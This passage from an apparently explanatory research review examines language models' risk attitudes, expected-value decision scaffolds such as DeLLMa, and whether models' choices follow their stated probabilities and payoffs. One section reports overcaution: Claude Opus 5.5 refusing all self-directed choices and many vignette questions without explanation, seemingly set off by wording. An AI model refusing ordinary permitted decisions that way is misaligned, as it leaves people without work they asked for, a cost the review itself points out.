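In one reply, Opus compared the gamble with a sure 6%. It calculated that the gamble would multiply the savings by 2.16 on average and the sure return by 1.79, then chose the sure return. In this reply and others like it, Opus gave several reasons:

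- A pension fund owes fixed amounts on known dates, so a shortfall hurts teachers and taxpayers more than a surplus helps them.
- The fund makes this choice once, so good and bad luck cannot average out.
- A manager with a legal duty to the teachers could not justify staking their savings on a coin flip.

These considerations are sensible, but they do not all favour the sure return. Opus wrote that the aim should be to maximise the probability of meeting the fund's obligations. In another reply, it wrote that pension funds typically assume a return of 6.5% to 7%. If this fund needs 7%, a sure 6% will fall short, while the gamble succeeds half the time. Gemini gave this argument for choosing the gamble over a sure 5%, although in other replies it chose the sure return to protect the same teachers.

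Opus also gave conflicting answers when the sure return was 5%, and one of them contains a mistake. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral investor and 1 for one with log utility. According to one reply, a coefficient of about 5 favours the sure return, which is correct. Another reply valued the gamble at about 5.9% a year even with a coefficient of 10, and chose the gamble. That figure would be right for a one-year bet, but here the same return repeats for ten years, which spreads the final outcomes much further apart and reduces the gamble's value to only about 2.8% a year. The sure 5% is better for any coefficient of 3 or more.

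The case for caution therefore depends on numbers that the prompt leaves out, such as the return the fund needs and how harmful a shortfall would be relative to the benefit of a surplus. Opus supplied its own numbers, which changed from one reply to the next.

### Refusals by Claude Opus 5.5

Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis. The model refused every time it was asked to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no stated use, and 69% of the time when it was asked to choose for a person. In the vignettes, it refused 70% of the questions about AI systems and 33% of those about people. The older Claude Opus 5 answered all 17,750 of the same questions.

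Opus 5.5 refused the question about AI oversight 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option was. Both versions describe the same decision, so the refusals are unlikely to reflect a view about its risks. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the wording triggered a safety filter. The refusals came with no explanation. In a working agent, a refusal like this can itself be risky, since it may leave an investment unsold or an alert unanswered.

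### Separating perceived risk from the decision

A cautious choice can have two causes. The agent may think the situation is dangerous, or it may need little danger to hold back. The lotteries avoid this ambiguity by stating the odds, but real tasks seldom do. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate the two causes in three simulated tasks, which they gave to six models and 100 people:

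- **Drone navigation.** The agent steers a drone across a grid with walls and hidden wind, one move at a time.
- **Clinical triage.** The agent watches a patient's vital signs change and assigns one of five levels of urgency.
- **Investment.** The agent sees 60 past prices for each of three assets and divides its money between them.

In each task, the agent also rated the danger from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues sorted its decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), and fitted the relationship between the two with an ordered logistic regression:

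log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx,

where Y is the decision category, x is the danger rating divided by 100, the θ's are cut-off points between categories and β measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. The fitted model gives an expected decision E(x) at every level of perceived danger. Averaging E(x) over all levels from 0 to 1 gives a score between 1 and 5, which Sun and colleagues call risk attitude. Two agents that both rate a patient's danger at 60 can then differ only in what they do about it.

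On this score, the models' order from most cautious to boldest in both triage and investment was Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. In the drone task, Grok 4 was the boldest, and the other five kept their order.

Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks once Grok 4 is left out. Leaving out the one exception after seeing the results is questionable, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the agreement. If the rankings were random, there would be less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting a perfect match by removing one of the six models.

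Grok's reversal may have more to do with the design of the drone task than with Grok. Sun and colleagues counted upward and downward moves as cautious corrections for the wind, and moves towards the goal as bold. But the wind pushes the drone sideways, along the line to the goal, so moving up or down does not correct for it. Vertical moves mostly take the drone around walls. Sun and colleagues also collected the danger rating after the flight, when the agent already knew how it went.

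A more general problem is that the method treats a rating of 60 as the same level of danger for every model. Suppose two models always choose the same portfolios, but one rates every market 20 points more dangerous. The method would score that model as bolder, because it appears to accept more danger. If some models consistently give higher ratings than others across tasks, the method could produce a stable ranking even if the models have the same risk attitude. Giving all the models the same stated danger level and comparing their decisions would help rule this out.

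### Why a stable ranking is compatible with shifting attitudes

Sun and colleagues describe risk attitude as a stable property of a model, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that it can change with the stakes, the recipient and the story. Both can be right, because Sun and colleagues compared models with one another, while Mikaelson and colleagues compared each model's choices across situations. Models could all be more cautious in triage than in investment and still rank in the same order of caution. Sun and colleagues themselves found that the danger level at which models switched to a more cautious decision differed between tasks.

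The order of the models can also change when only some of them respond to a new condition. Kimi K3 was roughly risk-neutral when it chose tokens for itself but the most cautious of the nine models when it chose for a person.

A stable ranking would help a hospital choose the more cautious of two models for triage. The hospital would still have to measure, in triage itself, how sick a patient must be before that model treats the case as urgent.

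### From lotteries to advice

The most direct test of whether lottery answers predict anything else comes from Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They began with 54 models and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently. Each model completed three kinds of test:

- surveys of its willingness to take risks, with questions about activities such as skydiving or voicing an unpopular opinion;
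- choices between a sure payment and a lottery, with prizes from $10 to $1 billion;
- advice on real dilemmas, including 508 that 254 people wrote about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career.

An AI judge compared pairs of replies to the same dilemma and picked the one that gave riskier advice. Models' survey scores predicted how risky their advice was, but their lottery scores did not and, if anything, had a slight negative correlation with it.

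The $10 lotteries failed to predict the models' advice partly because many models treated them as arithmetic problems. The most common score was that of an expected-value maximiser, and a test on which most models get the same score cannot predict how they differ elsewhere. Scores varied more when the prizes were larger, but they still did not predict the models' advice. Most of Anthropic's models, for example, were fairly bold in the survey and fairly cautious in the large lotteries.

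A language model's answers to survey questions about risks such as skydiving predict its choices in the dilemmas better than its lottery choices do. One possible explanation is that the survey and the dilemmas both call for a judgement in words, while a lottery encourages calculation. Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose survey answers predicted whether they preferred bolder advice, but whose choices in lotteries with real payouts did not.

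However, the survey only weakly predicts how risky a model's advice is. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often, and at the lowest reasoning setting this link disappeared. The 29 models also come from six developers, so they are not 29 independent cases.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether models gave bolder advice to people who scored as more willing to take risks on a survey. They detected no effect of the survey score, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out, and there is no sign that the models picked up risk attitudes from what people wrote.

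### Poker and foraging

An agent usually makes a series of decisions, each of which changes what it can do next, whereas giving advice takes a single reply. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions using Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players bet on private cards before any shared cards appear. Six models played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of themselves and 30 more against each other, for chips with no cash value.

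When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 bet in about 45% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about a fifth. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious, while the other four models barely changed. GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands at those tables and Gemini 8%. The published results do not include the chips lost in other hands, so it is unclear whether bold play was profitable.

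Rong and colleagues then increased each hand's opening forced bet from 10 chips to 200 in three steps, while each player still began with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back the most, and the share of hands it entered fell by about 5 percentage points with each increase. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed. Most models also became more cautious when they alone had fewer chips. Some of this may be sound strategy rather than a change in risk attitude, because the best way to play depends on how many chips a player has relative to the forced bets.

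The models saw only the current hand each time they acted, so they could not learn from earlier hands in the session or become more careful after a run of losses. An agent that keeps a record of its results might behave differently.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did have to learn from results. In the simulated task, an agent repeatedly chooses one of nine places to look for food. Places further out offer more food but carry a higher risk of capture by a predator. The agent knows the rewards in advance but can discover the risk only by trying. The study ran the task with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, and compared its choices with those of 764 people. The table covers the last 60 of 120 solo rounds.

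| | Average place (1 safest, 9 riskiest) | Rounds ending in capture | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 33% | 11.4 |
| Llama, no persona | 4.26 | 24% | 11.6 |
| Llama, risk-averse persona | 3.11 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Llama, neutral persona | 4.45 | 27% | 12.1 |
| Llama, risk-seeking persona | 7.18 | 58% | 14.7 |

Without a persona, Llama was a little more cautious than people, and its runs varied only about half as much as people did. Short descriptions of its attitude to risk had a large effect, with the risk-averse and risk-seeking personas ending up about four places apart, roughly three times the standard deviation among people. A sentence in the system prompt may therefore matter more than the choice of model, at least for Llama.

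Having a partner also changed agents' choices. When Okada and colleagues paired agents and averaged their two choices, both agents' choices moved towards each other. The more cautious agent shifted further, whereas in human pairs the bolder partner did. A cautious agent may therefore take more risks in a team than when tested alone.

None of these studies gave the same models both a lottery test and a task with many steps, so they cannot show directly how well one predicts the other. Comparisons across studies suggest the link may be weak. GPT-5.4 was the boldest model at poker, and GPT-5.2 was the boldest in Sun's triage and investment tasks. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is close to risk-neutral in small lotteries, and Fish and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra as their source of cautious advice. Their source of risky advice was Grok 4.20, although Grok 4 was the most cautious model in triage and investment.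 Some of these contrasts may come from changes in training between versions.

A simple, direct test would be to give the six poker models the token gamble and see whether those with higher certainty equivalents enter more hands. Mikaelson and colleagues themselves warn that lottery answers may not predict what agents do. For now, a principal who wants to know how an agent will handle risk has to test the agent on the task it will do, with the same prompt and similar stakes.

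## How an expected-value scaffold works

Testing an agent on its own task can show that it is too cautious or too bold, but not whether it misjudged the odds or judged them well and then chose badly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these two errors as separate sources of loss. An expected-value scaffold makes them easier to tell apart because it splits a decision into steps that someone can check separately.

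### Act or hold

The simplest scaffold has two actions and one uncertain event. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser deciding whether to offer academic support to a student at risk of dropping out. Needless support carries a loss of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out carries a loss of 1,000. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that the student will drop out.

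| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the actions | The task | Offer support, or hold back | A better option is missing, such as calling the student first |
| List the uncertain states | Whatever could change the result | The student drops out, or stays | The list omits a state that matters |
| Assign probabilities | The student's record | 20% and 80% | The estimate is too high or too low |
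| Assign payoffs | The principal's costs | 100 for needless support, 1,000 for a missed dropout | A cost is missing, or counts twice |
| Compute | The numbers above | Expected cost of 80 for support and 200 for holding back | The arithmetic is wrong |
| Choose | The two expected costs | Offer support | The model ignores the result |

The adviser should offer support even though the student will probably stay. To find the probability at which the answer changes, write p for the chance of a dropout. Support is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and holding back is a miss with probability p, so the two actions have equal expected costs when

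(1 − p) × false-alarm cost = p × miss cost.

Adding p × false-alarm cost to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the decision threshold:

p* = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost).

Here the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 9.1%. The adviser should offer support when the probability is above this and hold back when it is below. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so costs of 10 and 100 would give the same result.

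The miss cost has to be net of the cost of acting, which is easy to get wrong. In this example, each dropout without support results in a loss of 1,100. Support would have prevented that loss at a cost of 100, so failing to offer it costs a net 1,000. Entering the full 1,100 would lower the threshold to 0.083. The example also assumes that support always works. If it prevented only half of dropouts, the threshold would double to 0.18.

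If one of the costs is missing, the threshold can't be calculated and the numbers can't justify either action. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models detect a missing cost by replacing one with an irrelevant detail, such as the 45 minutes that the support takes. Six small open-weight models, answering without reasoning first, correctly identified which costs were missing (or that none were) in only 11% to 43% of cases.

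Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, prove that an error in the probability does no harm unless the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If the true chance of a dropout is 90% and the model estimates 50%, the adviser still offers support. But if the model estimates 12% when the true chance is 8%, the adviser offers support at an expected cost of 92, compared with 80 for holding back. An agent should therefore focus its effort on cases close to the threshold.

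A third action adds a second threshold. In one of Vatsa and Eiers's examples, a software test has failed, either because of a real bug or by accident. Dismissing the failure wastes two hours if the bug is real, undoing the latest code change wastes one hour if there is no bug, and passing the case to a person takes 15 minutes either way. Dismissing the failure wastes the least time on average when the chance of a real bug is below 12.5%, undoing the change does when it is above 75%, and passing the case to a person does when it is between the two.

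*CATWAY* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, then under the study's penalties the robot should act when the chance of danger is below about 5%, refuse when it is above 60%, and otherwise ask. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) also treats gathering information as an action with its own penalty. If a scaffold omits this option, the agent has to guess.

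### DeLLMa, the first full design

The adviser's problem listed its actions, event and costs. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first full scaffold for problems in which the model has to supply most of these itself. In one test, a Californian farmer with ten acres has to choose which fruit to plant to maximise profit. The prompt gives the current price and yield of each fruit and summarises a government report on the fruit market.

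The user lists the actions, for example a farmer planting apples or avocados. The farmer has to plant all ten acres with one fruit, and so can't limit risk by planting a mixture.

The model then lists the unknown factors that could affect profit and gives three possible values for each. With two fruits, there are six factors: the climate, supply-chain disruptions, and the price and yield of each fruit. These make 3⁶ = 729 possible states. With all seven fruits in the study, there are 16 factors and about 43 million states. The values are coarse. For example, a price can only rise, fall or stay the same, so a 2% rise and a 50% rise count as the same value.

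Next, the model rates how likely each value is, using six phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Code converts each phrase to a number and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1 for each factor. In one reply, GPT-4 called continued drought very likely, a mild improvement somewhat likely and a significant improvement unlikely. The paper does not print its conversion numbers, but if those phrases stood for 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the rescaled probabilities would be 53%, 35% and 12%. The drought that GPT-4 called very likely would then count as only slightly more likely than not. Wang and colleagues found that models differ widely in the probability they attach to a word such as "likely", so a fixed conversion table can't suit every model.

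The code calculates the probability of a whole state by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, which assumes that the factors are independent. Prices and yields usually are not, because a poor harvest tends to raise prices. Suppose a crop is equally likely to yield 1 ton that sells for $3 or 3 tons that sell for $1 each. It always earns $3, but treating price and yield as independent gives average earnings of $4 and a risk that does not exist. One state in the published prompts combines a significant improvement in the climate with lower yields and lower prices for both apples and avocados.

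Code then draws 64 states at random, according to their probabilities, and pairs each one with every action. The model sees these pairs in batches of 32 and ranks each batch from best to worst for the farmer. Consecutive batches share some pairs, which links the rankings together. The code breaks each ranking into pairwise comparisons and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

Pr(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B))).

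The fit gives each pair a utility U, chosen to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. Finally, code averages the utilities for each action over the n sampled states,

EU(action) ≈ (1/n) × [U(state 1, action) + … + U(state n, action)],

and returns the action with the highest average. Likely states need no extra weight at this point, because they already appear more often in the sample.

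But likely states may have received extra weight anyway. The ranking prompt repeated the likelihoods, and GPT-4 justified one of its top-ranked pairs partly by saying that continued drought was very likely. If a model ranks a pair higher because its state is probable, the probability counts twice. GPT-4 also misread some states, crediting one top-ranked pair with an increase in avocado yield when the state specified a decrease.

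### The farming and stock tests

Liu and colleagues made a test problem from every set of two or more of the seven fruits, for a total of 120. Of the fruits in each set, the correct answer was the one with the highest price multiplied by yield in the following year. The stock test had the same form, with seven stocks to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December. The choices in both tests were hypothetical and one-shot, but the data and outcomes were real.

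*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later used both tests to evaluate its own scaffold. The model lists the relevant attributes of each option, weights them, drops the minor ones and chooses by the total. The table gives the paper's reported share of correct answers, including the original DeLLMa results for GPT-4.

| | GPT-4, farming | GPT-4, stocks | GPT-4o, farming | GPT-4o, stocks |
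|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.5% | 27.5% | 50.8% | 26.7% |
| Majority of several answers | 27.5% | 25.8% | 48.3% | 27.5% |
| Reasoning in writing first | 38.3% | 23.3% | 56.7% | 24.2% |
| DeLLMa, using whole rankings | 70.0% | 61.7% | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DeLLMa, using only the top choice | 66.7% | 62.5% | 44.2% | 26.7% |
| DecisionFlow | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 64.7% |

Random guessing would score about 30%. With GPT-4, DeLLMa was more than twice as accurate as direct answers on both tests. Liu and colleagues compared their best version of DeLLMa with o1-preview, which scored 33.3% on farming and 35.0% on stocks.

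DeLLMa's advantage disappears with GPT-4o. Both versions did worse than a direct answer on farming, and both were close to chance on stocks. These figures come from a paper that presents a competing method, and differences in its implementation of DeLLMa could explain part of the drop. Still, the original gain evidently does not carry over automatically to a newer model.

The 120 farming problems also provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because they all depend on how the same seven fruits performed in a single year. A method that picked that year's best fruit whenever it was an option would get 63 problems right (52.5%), even if it got all the others wrong. If it also picked the second-best fruit whenever the best was unavailable, that would rise to 94 (78%). A score of 70% could therefore come from two or three good judgments or lucky guesses about individual fruits. The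 stock test has the same weakness because it uses a single month of prices.

Another problem is that answers were scored by hindsight. In the prompt for one menu, the latest earnings were about $11,100 per acre for grapefruit and $4,600 for apples. GPT-4, asked directly, chose grapefruit, which was marked wrong because apples earned more the following year. DeLLMa chose apples and was marked correct, but it is hard to see what in the prompt made apples the better bet when they had to close a 2.4-fold gap in one year.

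GPT-4 was clearly wrong in another direct answer, where it preferred grapes to avocados because of their higher yield. Multiplying the price and yield in the prompt gives about $6,300 per acre for grapes and $7,000 for avocados. This comparison took only one multiplication per fruit and no climate forecast. A rule that always picks the fruit with the highest current earnings would have been a useful baseline.

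Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of DeLLMa separately. In a smaller version with 16 sampled states, replacing GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities lowered accuracy on farming only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. With the same change, Gemini 1.5 also got two fewer problems right, and Claude 3 got ten fewer. For two of the three models, the probabilities contributed almost nothing, and most of the benefit seems to have come from comparing many imagined outcomes. More samples and more overlap between batches improved accuracy but required more computation. For a menu of four fruits, the full version used ten calls to the model and about 20,600 tokens, compared with one call and about 500 tokens for a direct answer.

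To check the models' rankings, people labelled which of two state-action pairs was better for the farmer or investor. GPT-4's rankings matched these labels 70.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5's 69.6% and Claude 3's 65.3%, while two annotators agreed with each other 77.5% of the time. The annotators were the paper's authors, so the study does not show whether the rankings match what farmers or investors want.

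Another re-test, in *PlanU* (2025), used Mistral 7B to plan moves with uncertain results in a block-stacking puzzle. DeLLMa beat other prompting methods on short tasks, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew. The test treated each plan as a single decision, so DeLLMa could not adjust its plan after seeing the result of a move. Both re-tests used older models, so neither shows how DeLLMa would perform with the leading models of 2026.

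### Why rankings cannot reveal a risk attitude

DeLLMa's way of finding utilities has a more basic flaw. Each pair the model ranks combines an action with a known state, so its outcome is certain. Ranking these outcomes gives only their order, but choosing between gambles also requires the distances between the outcomes' utilities. In the umbrella example, changing the numbers but not the order reversed the best choice. Economists call a utility ordinal if only the order matters and cardinal if the distances matter too, as *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (2009) explains.

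This can go badly, as a farmer's choice between crops shows. A steady crop earns $40,000, $41,000 or $42,000 in three equally likely states. The farmer compares it first with a crop that might bring a windfall, then with one that might fail. Suppose that in each comparison the scaffold scores the six possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Risky crop | Possible earnings | Average earnings | Average score | Steady crop's average score |
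|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible windfall | $200,000, $39,000 or $38,000 | $92,300 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible failure | $44,000, $43,000 or $0 | $29,000 | 4 | 3 |

The scaffold chooses the steady crop, which earns $41,000, over the windfall crop, which earns $92,300 on average. It then rejects the steady crop for one that earns only $29,000 on average and may earn nothing. It appears risk-averse in the first comparison and risk-seeking in the second, although the language model has expressed no attitude to risk. Spacing the ranked outcomes evenly is a simplification, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to one complete ranking also uses only their positions.

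With several rankings, the fit gives some information about distance, because it places two outcomes close together if their order often changes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, explain why this distance is a poor guide to importance. When people compare pairs of answers to train a language model, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore give both improvements about the same value, even though the medical one matters more. Similarly, a crop that reliably earns $1,000 more than another could get the same lead as one that reliably earns $100,000 more.

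Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. This measures how much more people value one outcome than another, but not necessarily their attitude to risk. *Expected utility* (2002) cites the statistician Leonard Savage's warning against confusing the utility that explains choices between gambles with the older idea of utility in situations without risk. The two can differ when, for example, a coffee drinker enjoys a second cup as much as the first but won't risk the first to get it.

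Finding out a chooser's attitude to risk requires choices that involve risk. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), for example, models stated their chances of completing a task and accepted or declined contracts that paid only if they completed it. The study used these estimates and decisions to infer each model's utility function. A scaffold, however, needs the principal's utility function rather than the model's.

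The farming test could have used dollar payoffs instead of rankings, because the farmer wanted to maximise profit. The model would have had to forecast amounts, such as a 10% price rise, instead of just "increase", and code could then have calculated each option's expected profit.

### Three grades of scaffold

Scaffolds also differ in how much they leave to the model.

| Grade | What the model writes | What selects the action |
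|---|---|---|
| Asking for the calculation | Free text that should include each option's expected value | The model |
| Requiring numbers in fixed fields | A probability and a decision, each in its own field | The model, but code can check the decision |
| Enforced rule | Probabilities, and payoffs if the principal has not supplied them | Code |

A sentence or two in the prompt is enough to ask for the calculation. In one of their prompts, Yamin and colleagues tell the model to estimate the probability, calculate the expected value of each choice and pick the better one. The model can still ignore its own result. In one medical case from Chen and colleagues, a model scored one strategy at 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.26 and another at 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.7) = 1.17, then chose the one with the lower score.

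Fixed fields make such contradictions easy to find. Yamin and colleagues required every reply to end with the probability and the decision on separate lines. If the student's adviser receives a reply with 0.20 in one field and HOLD in the other, a program given the costs can flag it because 0.20 is above the threshold of 0.091. The program can't determine which field is wrong. The model may have made a mistake, or HOLD may reflect a consideration that the two costs do not capture.

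An enforced rule removes the decision field, and code chooses the action instead. If the model supplies 0.20, the code compares it with the threshold of 0.091 and offers the student support. The action can no longer contradict the number, but if the model writes 0.02 by mistake, the student gets no help, and the model has no later step in which to correct the error. DeLLMa also enforces its rule in code, although its code works from verbal likelihoods and rankings instead of stated numbers.

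Vatsa and Eiers extend the enforced rule to tasks with many steps, such as helping a customer whose phone can't send picture messages. They count how often each fault occurred in past cases and how many messages the customer needs in order to check for it. Code then checks for the faults in order of probability per message, highest first. In their example, roaming is off in 75% of cases and takes one message to check. Airplane mode is on in 50% and also takes one message, while the network setting is wrong in 50% and takes two. Checking in that order takes 21 messages over eight past cases, and the other five orders take between 22 and 30. When a customer writes something that the code can't interpret, the language model replies.

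When there are no past cases to count, the model can estimate the probabilities itself. Vatsa and Eiers tested this in a simulated coding task, where they knew the true probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the probabilities, and code used them to calculate the best action for each situation. These actions averaged 29.9 minutes per task, the same as actions calculated from the true probabilities. When Opus 5.5 chose the actions itself with a quick judgement, it averaged 33.0 minutes. The older Opus 5, which reasoned before each choice, averaged 32.2 minutes. But Claude had also written the simulated task, including its probabilities, so they may have been unusually easy for Opus 5.5 to estimate.

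An enforced rule can only make decisions that someone has listed in advance. On the phone-support task, Vatsa and Eiers's code could have produced 98% of the turns that Opus 5.5 took when working alone. When another model, Qwen3.8-27B, fixed bugs in a software library, the figure was only 15% to 22%, because most of that work is writing new code.

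## Whether choices follow the stated numbers: prompting, enforcing and training

An expected-value scaffold is of little use if a model writes down sensible numbers and then makes a choice that contradicts them. A developer can try to prevent this by prompting the model to use its numbers, having code apply the decision rule, or training the model to apply the rule itself. Most tests of these methods use exam-style questions that the model can answer or decline, with hypothetical points at stake. Researchers can then check whether the answer was right and whether the choice matched the model's stated confidence, meaning the probability it gives that its answer is correct.

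### Asking for an explanation

Ge and colleagues added one of three instructions to each lottery question: reply with only A or B, add one brief sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. Most conversational models chose closest to expected value when asked for the single sentence, and asking for mathematics instead often undid some of the gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 was closest to expected value when it explained nothing. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller ones hardly changed, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 32B changed noticeably when asked for mathematics.

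The wording of the instructions probably explains much of this. They asked for the choice "plus" an explanation. Because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, a conversational model that kept to this order chose before it calculated. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this order with putting the explanation first. Most of their questions also listed 20 or 100 past outcomes, and a brief explanation leaves little room to average a long list.

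Calculating before choosing works much better, at least for some models. Yamin and colleagues tried their calculate-first prompt on six small open-weight models. When answering directly, all six contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of decisions. With the prompt, the three best performers (Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 4B and 9B) did so in only 5% to 8%. The other three still did so in 15% to 50% of decisions with written reasoning or a worked example.

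### Bets against a model's own forecasts

When a model has to form its own probabilities, larger models also contradict themselves. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with hypothetical bets. They began with a fair coin. A market put the chance of heads at 25%, and the model could bet up to $100. If p is the bettor's probability of heads and q is the market's lower one, a bettor who values money linearly should stake everything on heads. A bettor with log utility should stake the fraction

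(p − q) / (1 − q) = (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3,

or about $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini models sized every bet correctly, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

The models then bet on real forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, such as whether an AI company would reach $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They first gave a probability for each event, then received a betting prompt with the market's probability and an emphatic instruction to bet according to their own beliefs. Each model bet on the side its own forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. With log utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet given their own forecasts than a bet of zero would have been.

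The reversals likely happen because models confuse a probable outcome with an underpriced one. If a model puts an event at 70% and the market puts it at 90%, the event is likely but the better bet is against it. The coin test cannot detect this mistake, because heads and tails are equally likely. Sensibly adjusting a forecast towards the market price would not explain the reversals. A forecaster who starts at 70% and sees a market at 50% might settle on 60%, which still favours betting on the event.

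Pal and colleagues found milder inconsistencies in two other tasks. In one, a model answered trivia questions and could call a search tool that it knew to be reliable. Models generally searched more when they were less confident, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at defending confident answers and revising doubtful ones, while the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller open-weight models.

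Better-calibrated models did not reliably act more consistently. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Across the tests, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. Both figures are rough because each comparison included at most seven models.

Adding a sentence to the prompt made three open-weight models somewhat more consistent in the user-challenge task. On a scale from −1 to +1, consistency rose by 0.19 when the models also had to state their confidence as a percentage, by 0.12 when they were told to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others, and by 0.10 when they were told to answer succinctly. The last instruction does not mention confidence, so much of the benefit may come from something other than attention to the numbers.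 The size of these gains also depends on measuring confidence by how often a model repeats the same answer. When confidence was measured from the model's word probabilities, no gain exceeded 0.06.

Models seem to use some form of confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Qwen 80B abstained more often as its confidence fell. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 67.5% confidence, although the prompt gave no threshold. A model can follow its confidence and still ignore the payoffs if it applies the same threshold whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

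### Announcing the payoffs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to shift that threshold by prompting alone. Their prompt asks for an answer and a confidence figure, and it adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. It also announces 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

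so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 70%. When a model declined, the researchers then required a best guess, which showed whether it had been right to hold back.

With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. With I-CALM it answered 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong, but only 19% of those it would have got right.

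GPT-5 mini still answered too often for the announced payoffs. With 36% of its answers wrong, it averaged about 0.29 points per answer, less than the 0.4 points for declining. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged about 0.36 and Llama 3 8B about −0.03. All three would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question.

GPT-5 mini's choices followed the payoffs only loosely, even when the payoffs were more extreme. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%. The model's error rate among its answers stayed at about 42% (this test appears to have used the prompt without the five principles). When they instead raised the reward for declining to 40 points, the model should never have answered, because a correct answer earned only 1 point. It still answered 68% of the questions it could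 get right. The reward for declining affected the model's choices more than the penalty did, but the model did not weigh one against the other.

When the prompt left out the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of questions and made more errors. When it left out the request for confidence, the model answered only 25% and withheld many correct answers. On average, I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better than a simple rule that showed only the model's most confident answers, but that gain came mostly from Llama. I-CALM did 78% better than the rule with Llama, 16% better with Gemini and 8% worse with GPT-5 mini.

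### More caution without more attention to the stakes

A prompt can make a model much more cautious without making it respond to the payoffs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open-weight models on factual questions. The prompt stated a threshold t and awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

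Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Some models also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed belief about the answer can justify. One version did this on 40% of questions.

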